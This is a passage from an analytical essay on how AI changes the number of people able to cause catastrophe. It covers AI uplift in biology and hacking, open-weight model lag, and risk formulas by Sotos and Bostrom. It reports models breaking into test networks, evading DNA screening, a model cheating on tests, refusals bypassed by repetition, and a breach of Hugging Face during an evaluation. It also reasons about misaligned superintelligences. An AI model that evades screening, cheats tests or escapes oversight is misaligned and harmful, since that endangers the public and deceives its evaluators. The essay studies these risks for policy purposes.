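AI makes a much bigger difference when the work takes place on a computer. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate on eight sets of digital tasks than novices with only the internet. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found that AI made non-experts almost five times more likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*.

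Transformer also quotes AISI as finding that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI's help. This is compatible with Hong and colleagues' main result, though it points in the opposite direction. Five of their novices succeeded without AI, so success is evidence of uplift (the extra chance of completing a harmful task that a tool gives someone) only when a comparable group without AI does worse.

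Developers' own trials show how much the results depend on the test. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2025 laboratory trial by Anthropic that had eight participants and found no evidence of uplift, and another trial with uplift ratios of 2.53 for Anthropic's Opus 4 model and 1.70 for its Sonnet 4. In November 2026, the developer Reflection published a small trial in which novices planned the reconstruction of a dangerous virus but did no laboratory work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither Reflection's Beam nor Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, offers novices material uplift.

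That conclusion is Reflection's judgement of its own product, and it is stronger than the evidence supports. The sample was small and included one extreme result, so it cannot rule out a sizeable effect. The trial was also designed to test whether Beam helps more than Kimi K3. That is a reasonable question for a company deciding on a release, but if each new model is compared only with the last, nobody measures how much all of them together help people compared with having no AI.

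Agents, meaning AI systems that carry out a series of actions by themselves, are more relevant to whether AI can replace human helpers. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tested agents on work that combines biology and software, and the leading models matched or exceeded human experts. In a real laboratory, an OpenAI model wrote and ran instructions for a liquid-handling robot, which then assembled DNA. A technician would normally do that job. It is one step of many, and someone still has to own the robot and stock it, but the result shows that AI can replace some of the manual work helpers do, as well as some of the advice they give.

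These results offer little support for Turchin's figure of millions. Even at the top of Hong and colleagues' interval, the number of novices able to do a typical task would rise only 2.6-fold. Going from Sotos's count of 180,000 geneticists to two million people would take an eleven-fold rise, and that count was itself doubtful. AI may also help trained people more than novices, because trained people can ask better questions and notice wrong answers. Hong and colleagues suggest this as one reason their results fell short of what the benchmarks implied. If they are right, AI would mostly make existing biologists more capable, and the number of capable actors would stay closer to the number of people with training.

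### Attacks on computer networks

AI has advanced further in hacking, which requires no laboratory skills. AISI measures the length of the cyber tasks that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, based on how long a human expert would need for them. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, whereas in November 2025 it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI can no longer measure the best systems precisely this way, because its test set has few of the longest tasks and the newest models complete nearly all of them.

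AISI also builds simulated company networks for models to attack. Attacking one of them requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. By May 2026, Mythos Preview had completed that attack in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The networks had no defenders, and the models began with access that a real attacker would first have to gain.

In September OpenAI placed its GPT-6 Astra model at "Critical", the top level of its own scale for cyber risk. A model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra had found and used two unknown flaws during an internal test, and that OpenAI would limit the model's release. The security company Irregular tested Astra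 separately, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

By December, AISI had results from a harder test. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the target as a simulated research company whose network had up-to-date protections and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, gained control of the research computers in every run they completed, while an older OpenAI model failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models received only an objective and built their own tools.

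The test was still easier than a real attack on a well-run organisation. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and one important Windows protection was off for technical reasons. No security team, human or machine, responded to the intrusion, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautioned that the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own.

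AI has probably reduced the number of people needed for hacking. One person with a suitable model and a few hundred dollars may now be able to do work that once required several specialists. The work may not even need a person, since OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026.

### Does cyber power amount to power over civilisation?

An attacker who controls a company's computers is still far from being able to cause a global catastrophe. A cyberattack kills people only through the things that computers control, such as electricity, water, hospitals and weapons. To kill even 1 per cent of humanity, an attacker would probably have to disable such systems in many countries and keep them disabled despite engineers' efforts to restore them. No AISI test measures an ability like that. A model that can break into a simulated office network may not be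 able to damage a power station, and most people would survive even a long blackout while repairs went on.

The main reason not to dismiss the possibility is the low price of an attempt. At $168 each, 10,000 attempts would cost about $1.7 million, which many individuals could afford. Human hackers are scarce, so even a state has to choose its targets, whereas someone with enough computing power could attack thousands of organisations at once. Real networks differ from AISI's, and most attempts might fail, but each failure would matter less to an attacker who could make thousands of attempts.

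Hacking might also lead to catastrophe indirectly. An intruder could steal the parameters of a restricted AI model and run it without safeguards, or steal designs from a biological laboratory. Kallenborn and Ackerman's scenario, in which someone provokes a nuclear war by interfering with warning systems, would also become more worrying, although nothing in these tests resembles those systems. The evidence suggests that AI is increasing the number of people who can do serious damage, a group Rees expected to number in the millions. It does not yet show that any of them could cause a global catastrophe by hacking alone.

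### How quickly a capability spreads

If only a few companies controlled the most dangerous models, they could decide who used them. Open-weight models limit how long that control lasts. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been about four months behind the best closed ones since January. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a newer analysis by Epoch's Alexander Barry, compares GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with earlier closed models and estimates a slightly longer lag.

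| What the comparison covers | Open-weight models | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General capability (Epoch AI) | The best since January 2026 | About 4 months on average |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Simulated network attacks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Cyber capability index (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The price of a given AI capability also falls. AISI compared pairs of models on tasks that both models always solved. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, cost $0.28, or about a forty-fifth as much. The saving was smaller in another pair, where Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. These are advertised prices from competing companies, so part of the difference may come from profit margins, but the advertised price is still what a would-be attacker pays.

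A short lag undermines any plan that relies on restricting access. A developer might discover that its new model would let a single person cause a catastrophe, and give it only to vetted users. If open-weight developers match the model six months later, the restriction has delayed wider access by only six months. Once people have downloaded the parameters, nobody can recall them, and anyone can remove the safeguards. One company's caution therefore cannot keep the number of capable actors low for long. Every developer able to build such a model would have to hold back, including those trying to catch up with the leaders. Scarce material has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, but no similar shortage limits the spread of an AI model, because copying it costs almost nothing.

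The lag may not stay this short. AISI warned in July that it could not tell from its estimate whether open-weight models would repeat the sudden improvement of Mythos Preview. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, soon came close on one test, building working browser attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. The figures come from Anthropic, which sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3.

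Other results are less dramatic. A joint British and American evaluation found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading US models by a wide margin on cyberattacks, according to The Decoder. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed only three of Irregular's 13 simulated attack scenarios, though it refused none of them. In separate tests where models searched familiar open-source code for flaws, remembered code contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful GLM-5.3 runs that Irregular examined, so some scores may overstate how well the model would do on software it has never seen. All of these comparisons concern general capability or hacking. AISI declines to draw conclusions about other fields, and the lag for biological knowledge could be longer or shorter.

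### Safeguards, materials and defence

Safeguards on closed models have improved. OpenAI reports that, in testing, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor. At that rate, if each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times would have roughly a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, repeated attempts would make detection more likely, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. A model on a private computer has no such monitoring. AISI got past the occasional refusals of DeepSeek V4-Pro with only a few repeated attempts.

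Materials are a stronger barrier, because intelligence cannot create them. Nielsen describes Ted Taylor, a leading American nuclear weapons designer, who believed a simple home-made bomb was possible. Taylor's remarks prompted at least two people to produce plausible designs, but as far as Nielsen knows nobody built one, perhaps because they could not get the nuclear material. An AI that explained bomb design perfectly would not remove that obstacle.

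Biology has weaker versions of the same barrier. Governments can control the equipment for making DNA, and suppliers can screen orders for dangerous sequences. Nielsen calls these measures, together with policing, intelligence work and help from AI itself, the best sceptical reply to his scenario. But screening partly depends on software, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* mentions a test in which AI agents were better than the typical expert at evading screening. Screening protects the public only if suppliers improve it as quickly as AI gets better at evading it.

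Defenders can use AI too. Cyber defenders have told AISI of significant advances in using recent models to find flaws, and OpenAI was reporting the two flaws Astra discovered to the software's maintainers. If defenders get the best closed models first, the open-weight lag gives them several months to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have equivalent tools. How much they gain depends on whether organisations act in time. In NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Haigh warns that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". He advises them to fix known flaws within hours instead of days, and to replace systems they cannot update.

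Defence is harder in biology because people can't download a repair. AI might help a laboratory design a vaccine quickly, but factories would still have to make it and clinics would have to give it to billions of people. Nielsen accepts that societies have usually dealt with new dangers as they arose. But he worries that this works only when capabilities grow slowly enough for institutions to adapt, and that some weapons are much easier to use than to defend against. The pace of the cyber results makes the first worry reasonable. For biology, Hong and colleagues' trial suggests that practical obstacles have so far left more time to adapt than scores on digital tests would imply.

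### Results to look for

The most useful single test would be to repeat Hong and colleagues' trial with current models. It would need more participants or more time, and ideally participants would have to obtain materials and connect the steps themselves. If a third of the AI group finished and only a few per cent of the internet group did, that would be strong evidence that AI was putting biological weapons within reach of new people. If novices still failed while trained biologists gained a great deal, AI would be increasing specialists' power more than their number. Reflection has begun laboratory trials with more capable models, but outside researchers would need to check a developer's results.

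To test hacking ability, AISI could have an active security team defend its hardened network against AI models. If the models repeatedly failed, that would suggest that ordinary defences still work. But if a lone attacker used AI to shut down essential services in several countries for weeks, that would be the first real evidence that cyber power can approach the scale of a global catastrophe.

Haigh expects open-weight models to match Astra's cyber capabilities during 2027. If they do, restricted access will again have delayed the spread of such capabilities by only months. If no open-weight model matches Astra by the end of 2027, or the lag grows to several years, developers and governments may be able to keep the number of capable actors small for longer than the record so far suggests.

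## How does the risk depend on the number of agents?

The risk of a catastrophe rises with the number of actors who could cause one and with how likely each is to do it. Sotos, who tried to count the people able to create a plague, combines these two factors in a simple formula. He introduced it in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) to estimate how long technological civilisations survive, and in 2021 he used it to argue that superintelligence is a minor danger.

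### A formula for the risk

Sotos starts with N actors who are each able to end civilisation, by which he means human extinction or a loss of technology so deep that people could no longer communicate between the stars. He assumes that they act independently and that each has the same chance, P, of ending civilisation in any given year. The chance that one actor does not do so in a year is 1 − P, so the chance that none of them does so in y years is (1 − P) multiplied by itself N × y times. Setting this to one half and solving for y gives the median survival time, the point by which civilisation is as likely as not to have ended:

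median survival time = ln(0.5) / (N × ln(1 − P))

When P is small, the median is very nearly 0.69 divided by N × P. Doubling either the number of actors or the chance that each acts therefore halves the median.

His main example has 3,000 molecular biologists who know how to end civilisation, each with a one-in-a-million chance of doing so per year. Together they pose a risk of about 0.3 per cent a year, and the median time until one of them does it is 231 years. Adding a superintelligence that is as likely to act as each biologist raises N to 3,001 and shortens the median by 28 days. With 30,000 biologists, the median is 23 years, and adding the superintelligence shortens it by less than seven hours.

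A superintelligence might be far more dangerous than a biologist, so Sotos counts it as several actors. A machine with a hundred times the usual P counts as a hundred biologists, an approximation that is accurate as long as no actor's P exceeds about 10 per cent a year. In a 2008 survey by Sandberg and Bostrom, researchers gave a 5 per cent chance that a superintelligence would kill a billion people before 2100. For a severe case, Sotos raised this to 5 per cent every year, which would make the machine equivalent to 50,000 more biologists. He thinks the world is likely to have that many capable people before it has a murderous superintelligence.

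He also notes that the total risk cannot exceed 100 per cent. If people already have a 99 per cent chance of ending civilisation within 20 years, even a machine certain to end it could add only one percentage point. He concludes that worries about superintelligence are "at most secondary, and possibly superfluous".

Sotos treats a superintelligence as just another actor because he thinks the danger comes from the tools, most of which already exist under human control. A superintelligence might design new weapons, but it could not produce them instantly. If its plan needed seven billion doses of vaccine-resistant smallpox, people would have some time to stop it.

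### How much room is left below the ceiling?

The 3,000 biologists in the main example have only about a 6 per cent chance of ending civilisation in 20 years, so a superintelligent machine could add a great deal to the risk. Each biologist would have to be about 77 times more dangerous to bring that chance to 99 per cent. Sotos does not calculate the effect of adding his machine, with its 5 per cent risk per year, to this example, but his formula shows that the median time until civilisation ends would fall from 231 years to about 13. That is hard to reconcile with his claim that superintelligence hardly matters. The claim works better with the 180,000 geneticists he counted, for whom the machine would reduce the median from 3.8 years to about three.

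The ceiling effect also works in both directions. If a superintelligence were nearly certain to end civilisation, the biologists would add almost no risk, and the same reasoning would make biotechnology look unimportant. When two dangers are each nearly certain to be fatal, removing only one saves almost nobody, so a small added risk is no reason to ignore either. Sotos notes a paradox: AI that makes bioweapons easier to create could reduce the threat from superintelligence, because it would leave less risk for a superintelligence to add, even though the world would be more dangerous than before.

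He has a better argument for dealing with biotechnology first, one that doesn't depend on the ceiling effect. He says software that excels at biology must exist before a superintelligence does, because a superintelligence has to excel at nearly everything. People could misuse that software in the meantime, and measures that make laboratories harder to misuse would restrain both people and machines. But the order is less certain than it seemed in 2021, because recent AI models have improved at biology, hacking and many other tasks at the same time, so the gap between the two dangers could be short.

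### What if the number of actors keeps growing?

The 231-year figure assumes N stays at 3,000, but Turchin's argument is about a growing number. Suppose, extending Sotos's example, that N starts at 3,000 and doubles every five years while P stays at one in a million. There would be 48,000 capable actors after 20 years, and the chance of collapse within those 20 years would be about 28 per cent, compared with 6 per cent if N stayed constant. The median time to collapse would fall from 231 years to about 25. The five-year doubling time is only an illustration, but it shows that a world with a low risk of collapse this year can still be unlikely to last a century.

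A world with millions of capable actors would be far more dangerous. With one million actors and the same P, the median time until civilisation ends is about eight months. For the median to be 50 years, each actor could have only a one-in-72-million chance per year of ending civilisation. Turchin's sequence requires civilisation to survive this stage long enough to build a superintelligence, so either these actors would have to be much less dangerous individually than the biologists in the example, or the stage would have to be very short. These figures are consistent with Rees's suspicion that such a world is too unstable to exist.

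### Are the actors independent and equally dangerous?

Nobody has measured P. Sotos chose one in a million for his example and suspects that it is higher. But if 180,000 people had been able to end civilisation since the end of 2015, and P were one in a million, the chance of reaching the end of 2026 without a collapse would have been only about 14 per cent. If P were ten times higher, it would have been about one in 400 million. This suggests that his estimates of N and P cannot both be right. Survival is weaker evidence than these figures imply, because after a collapse there might be nobody left to do the calculation. Even so, the simplest explanation is that few of the 180,000 could really end civilisation, which fits the earlier doubts about his count.

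The formula also assumes that agents act independently. If the same influences led all 3,000 biologists to act in the same years and hold back in the others, each could still have a one-in-a-million chance of acting per year, but the chance that at least one of them acted would also be one in a million, instead of 0.3 per cent. Such correlation makes the total risk smaller than the formula implies. Imitation could make it larger, because one attack might inspire others and raise P for everybody. A failed attack might also frighten governments into restricting materials, which would lower both N and P. The formula leaves out these reactions, so it works better for comparing cases than for predicting a date.

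The assumption that everyone has the same P is less of a problem. As long as each P is small, the total risk depends on the number of actors multiplied by their average P, however much P varies among them. This reconciles two claims in *The map of agents which may create x-risks*, where Turchin dismisses individual motives but then suggests trying to control the agents' "medium" mood. He is right to set individual motives aside, because they affect the total only through the average. Making capable people half as likely to cause a catastrophe would reduce the risk as much as halving their number.

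A simple count of agents can mislead because the risk also depends on the average chance that each one acts. Sotos infers that the weapon with the most potential users dominates the total risk. This puts biotechnology well ahead of nuclear weapons, since he thinks only two people could trigger a nuclear catastrophe. That follows only if a national leader is no more likely to act than a biologist. If each of the two leaders had a 0.5 per cent chance per year of starting a civilisation-ending war, together they would be as dangerous as 10,000 of his biologists.

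### A superintelligence that removes the other actors

In the formula, a new superintelligence leaves everyone else as capable as before, but in Turchin's last stage only one agent remains. If a superintelligence took away every other actor's ability to end civilisation, the yearly risk would be the superintelligence's own P instead of the sum of everyone's risks. The table extends Sotos's formula to this case, with P at one in a million for each person.

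| People able to end civilisation | Median survival time without the machine | The machine lowers the yearly risk if its own P is below |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 231 years | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 23 years | 3% |
| 180,000 | 3.8 years | 16% |
| 1,000,000 | 8 months | 63% |

A machine with a 5 per cent chance of ending civilisation per year is as dangerous as 50,000 biologists, so replacing 3,000 biologists with it would greatly increase the risk, while replacing 180,000 would reduce it. The case for a protective superintelligence is therefore strongest where there are many biologists, which is also where Sotos thinks superintelligence matters least. He mentions the idea of hurrying to build a benevolent one as a protector, but dismisses it in a footnote as a literal *deus ex machina* and the height of hubris. That may be a good reason not to attempt it, but it does not show that a superintelligence,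 once built, would leave the other actors alone.

A constant yearly P may also be the wrong way to describe the risk from a superintelligence. A biologist may become desperate or careless in any year, but much of the danger from a superintelligence would depend on the goals it had from the start. Suppose a machine had a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity soon after its creation, and otherwise protected it for ever. The total risk would be 10 per cent however long the future lasted, whereas 3,000 biologists would reach that total in 35 years. If the machine had a 90 per cent chance of being hostile, the biologists would take nearly 770 years to reach the same risk. Two people could therefore agree on every probability but disagree about whether to build the machine, because one cares mostly about the next few decades and the other about the next ten thousand years. This comparison favours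 the machine by ignoring the chance that its goals change later or that it makes a fatal mistake.

### Would many superintelligences be safer than one?

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare a future shaped by one superintelligence with a future shaped by many. In their example, each new system has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, meaning that its values match humanity's. If one system defeats all the others, there is a 10 per cent chance that it is aligned. If a large population of systems survives, about a tenth of them will be aligned and can act as humanity's advocates. They tentatively prefer the future with many systems, since people might survive it as long as a "critical mass" of systems were on their side. Even without a critical mass, people might keep some influence by joining a coalition, as small states do in international politics.

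Whether this is right depends on what the aligned and misaligned systems can do to each other. Suppose there are ten systems and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned. If a single aligned system can protect humanity from all the rest, humanity is safe unless all ten are misaligned, so it has about a 65 per cent chance of being safe. If a single misaligned system can destroy humanity whatever the others do, humanity is safe only if all ten are aligned, which has a one in ten billion chance. These figures are simple probability calculations, not results from the philosophers' paper.

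| Humanity is safe if | Each system 10% likely to be aligned | Each 50% likely | Each 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is one system and it is aligned | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| At least one of ten is aligned | 65% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| At least six of ten are aligned | 0.015% | 38% | 99.8% |
| All ten are aligned | One in ten billion | 0.1% | 35% |

In the case that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein describe, the risk depends on how large the critical mass of aligned systems has to be. With ten systems that each have a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, humanity's chance is 26 per cent if it needs two aligned systems and only 7 per cent if it needs three, compared with 10 per cent if it relies on a single system. In larger populations, either success or failure becomes almost certain. With a hundred systems, humanity would have about a 98 per cent chance if it needed five aligned ones and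 a 0.2 per cent chance if it needed 20. Having many systems looks safer in the thought experiment because it is easy to assume that a tenth of them would be enough.

Sotos assumes in his formula that any one actor can end civilisation and that no other actor can prevent it. He defends this for biology by arguing that countermeasures are slow and that a defender has to prepare for every possible attack, while an attacker needs only one. A vaccine, unlike a weapon, also has to be safe. If he is right, nine aligned superintelligences might be unable to save most people from a pathogen released by the tenth, unless they discovered the plan beforehand. Aligned systems would have a better chance against slower threats, such as an attempt to take over the economy, because they would have time to notice and respond.

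The 10 per cent figure might change as the number of systems grows. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) warns that companies or nations close to building a superintelligence may cut corners on its ethics to get one. If competition among ten developers reduced each system's chance of alignment from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the chance of getting at least one aligned system would be slightly under 10 per cent. Having many systems would then offer no advantage, even if one aligned system were enough to protect everybody. The calculations also assume that the systems succeed or fail independently, but ten copies of one model would probably share its flaws.

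Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give further reasons for caution. They accept that gambling on one system could be safer if several superintelligences were likely to fight long, pointless wars that killed human civilians. They also mention that alignment might make a system slightly less capable, in which case the aligned tenth would have less than a tenth of the power. Finally, they distinguish between the best outcome once superintelligences exist and the best policy beforehand. More projects might not make people safer overall, because although they would make several surviving systems more likely, they would also make it harder for humanity to agree never to build such systems, or to detect and disable dangerous ones.

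*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) concludes that competition among several AIs is better for humanity than domination by one in every final scenario, though people could still be miserable. That is too strong, since competition is clearly worse if one hostile system is enough to kill everyone. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith argues that the number of systems does not determine the level of risk. Many misaligned AIs could compete and make deals with one another while people permanently lost all power, which would be little better for those people than losing it to a single machine.

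### The benefits and dangers of a single authority

Bostrom thinks a singleton could be good, bad or neutral. Its main benefit would be that it could solve coordination problems that may be unsolvable while several independent powers remain. It could end arms races, which are costly even without a war and could lead to extinction if they produced powerful enough weapons. It could prevent a race to colonise space that used up resources everyone might have shared. If a singleton existed before any state or small elite gained an overwhelming technological lead, it could also distribute the benefits of new technology more fairly than the winner of a race would. It could change evolutionary pressures if competition were favouring ways of life that nobody would want.

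The main danger of a singleton is that it could be bad. A single state can also turn bad, but the rest of the world limits the damage. Its neighbours may overtake it or intervene, some of its people may leave, and more successful countries offer reformers ideas, technology and an example. A bad singleton would have no neighbours, and Bostrom thinks that advanced surveillance and mind control could make a singleton stable for ever. A commenter on *The map of agents which may create x-risks* said that North Korea would be more stable if it governed the whole world, because it would face neither foreign pressure nor technology from freer countries.

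These protections work best against slow failures. Other countries can learn from a ruinous economic policy over several decades, but a pandemic could kill most of their people before they had time to learn from it. A world of many powers is therefore good at limiting bad government and poor at preventing sudden disasters that cross borders, while a singleton might be the reverse. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could keep some of both advantages by maintaining a variety of societies within it. But those societies would exist only with the singleton's permission, so they would offer little protection if it turned bad.

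The risk also depends on how a singleton forms. Bostrom warns that trying to create one by force could be damaging and dangerous if its opponents were powerful, and that trying to prevent one could sometimes be dangerous too. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* calls the choice between one superintelligence and many a "real dilemma", because competing systems could harm some humans badly, but a single system would have absolute power over humanity, and the people involved would be greatly tempted to abuse it.

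### Does having fewer agents lower the risk?

Turchin's advice to reduce the number of agents is sound for people with dangerous pathogens, because each one adds to the danger, few could stop another from acting, and keeping the materials from most of them does not make the rest more dangerous. Reducing the number of capable people from 180,000 to 3,000 would cut the risk by a factor of about 60 if the average P stayed the same.

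The advice to reduce the number of agents is much less reliable for the last step, to a single agent. Disarming 3,000 people raises the overall risk if the power that disarms them has a 5 per cent chance of ending civilisation each year, but lowers it if that chance is 0.1 per cent. Having fewer superintelligences is better only if one bad system can do more harm than the good ones can prevent, and nobody yet knows whether it could. These calculations also don't count permanent tyranny as a failure, although a single agent might make it more likely even while keeping everyone alive.

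Better evidence on P would help most. Governments could record how often people with access to dangerous pathogens try to misuse them or accidentally release them, and check whether incidents rise in proportion to the number of such people. A proportional rise would support Sotos's assumption that each new actor adds a similar amount of risk. If incidents stayed flat, the newcomers would be either less dangerous or less capable than he supposes. To inform the choice between one AI and many, researchers could give several AI systems from different developers a simulated city to protect, secretly instruct one to sabotage it, and see how many defenders it takes to stop the saboteur. If one defender were usually enough, that would favour having many systems, whereas a saboteur that usually won against nine would favour having as few as possible.

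## Must a world of many dangerous actors end under a single authority?

Turchin's sequence requires some process that turns millions of capable actors into one, and the first candidate is political. If ordinary people could destroy civilisation, the public might accept almost any authority able to stop them. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) describes in detail what such an authority would have to do.

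Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (moderately harmful, or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided black balls by luck, not by being especially careful or wise.

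### The "easy nukes" thought experiment

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, on which atomic bombs depend. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom imagines a world in which a bomb needed only a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass.

In this imagined history, Szilard wants to keep the discovery secret, but he cannot persuade many physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. The US government could close every physics department, but scientists abroad and some students would work out what it was hiding. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but some people would hide theirs. In Bostrom's optimistic version, people flee the cities, and the authorities raid homes and execute those who keep forbidden materials. In the pessimistic version,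 factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb.

No single person in this story can devastate civilisation, since each bomb destroys one city. The smallest group that could do so therefore has hundreds of members. But they don't have to meet, trust one another or share an aim, so the difficulty of recruiting a team, which holds back real terrorist groups, gives no protection. Bostrom expects hundreds of people to act independently, for reasons such as revenge, extortion, mental illness or curiosity.

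### What the hypothesis claims

The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- **Limited policing.** States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing illegal things, even things that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
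- **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states when their vital security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent is about 1.2 billion people today and, as a share of humanity, more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. He set the threshold below extinction because he wanted to know when people would have good reason to accept drastic measures, and a disaster far short of extinction would give them one.

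"Easy nukes" is an example of a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will almost certainly cause devastation. Ease and destructiveness can substitute for each other. Suppose five semi-skilled people could make a weapon in a year. Most cities would probably survive if the weapon were a small nuclear bomb, but Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years if it were a pathogen that could kill billions after a single release.

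His other types do not require dangerous technology to spread to individuals. In Type-2a, a few powerful states have strong incentives to use weapons they already hold, as two superpowers would if either could escape retaliation by striking first. In Type-2b, huge numbers of people each do slight damage that adds up to a catastrophe none of them could cause alone, as with much more severe global warming. In Type-0, a new technology carries a hidden danger and destroys civilisation by accident. Turchin's stage of millions of capable actors corresponds only to Type-1, so keeping weapons away from individuals would leave the other dangers in place.

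Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false.

### Policing and global governance

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe. He rejects a general halt to technology as unrealistic and ruinous. He also expects little from changing people's motives. He estimates that halving the number of people who would destroy civilization if they could might reduce Type-1 risk, the risk from technologies that let small groups cause mass destruction, by only 5 or 10 per cent.

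This estimate depends on how little anyone knows about future weapons. If a weapon let one person kill a million people, about 1,200 attackers would have to use it to reach Bostrom's threshold. If it let one person kill everyone, a single attacker would be enough. Halving the residual prevents devastation only if the number of attackers needed is between half the old total and the old total. If that number is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude from one to 1,200, a factor of two covers about a tenth of the range. In Sotos's formula, by contrast, halving the average chance of acting halves a small yearly risk. The two results are compatible because Sotos's example concerns rare attacks, while Bostrom assumes a technology so easy to use that there may already be more attackers than devastation requires.

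That leaves preventive policing and global governance. Bostrom illustrates the first with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes suspicious ones to human officers, who can question the wearer or send police. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

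The system would have to be extremely accurate. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred by any punishment, and one in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide. Suppose each of them made one attempt and a single success would devastate civilisation. To keep the chance of disaster to 1 per cent, the police could miss only about one attempt in 800,000. If the system also wrongly flagged one innocent person in 10,000, it would flag 800,000 innocent people, or a hundred for every plotter. Bostrom suggests that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support jailing innocent people in that proportion.

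Global governance would have to stop states from using catastrophic weapons and compel reluctant states to police their own citizens, since one careless country could endanger everyone. Bostrom does not require it to settle other disputes. He says one superpower would be enough if it could impose a rescue plan on the rest of the world in an emergency. This power is narrower than that of his singleton, which also controls taxation and territory.

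Near-perfect policing would reduce the number of actors able to cause a catastrophe, because anyone the police are certain to stop cannot cause one. Effective governance would reduce the number of top-level powers, at least in matters of mass destruction. Together, the two remedies would largely achieve what the last step of Turchin's argument requires, but the remaining authority could be a human institution.

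### Would anyone build the authority in time?

Under the hypothesis, the world either creates these powers or is devastated. A strong need for the powers does not guarantee that the world will create them in time.

Bostrom's discussion of the Cold War is a reason to expect delay. Both sides accepted that nuclear war could annihilate them, and scrapping most of the weapons would have saved money and reduced the danger, yet after several decades of effort they had achieved only limited disarmament. International agreements can take decades to negotiate, and a country that agreed early may change its mind before the last one signs. A surveillance system would take years to build. But a laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger might explain the next week how anyone could turn it into a weapon.

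The type of weapon also affects whether people would act. After several cities had burned, few would doubt that easy nukes were real, and Bostrom expects strong support for extreme measures. A pathogen that killed billions on its first use would give no such warning. People are therefore most likely to create a single authority out of fear if civilisation can survive several uses of the weapon. Bostrom points out in his earlier paper on singletons that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars, and that another catastrophic war could increase support for a singleton. Those wars left functioning governments that could draft a charter.

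By Sotos's formula, a world with a million actors as dangerous as the biologists in his model would probably last less than a year. No treaty of this importance has been agreed that quickly. A single authority could prevent this only if people built it while there were still few capable actors, before the danger had become obvious to everyone.

### Could narrower measures be enough?

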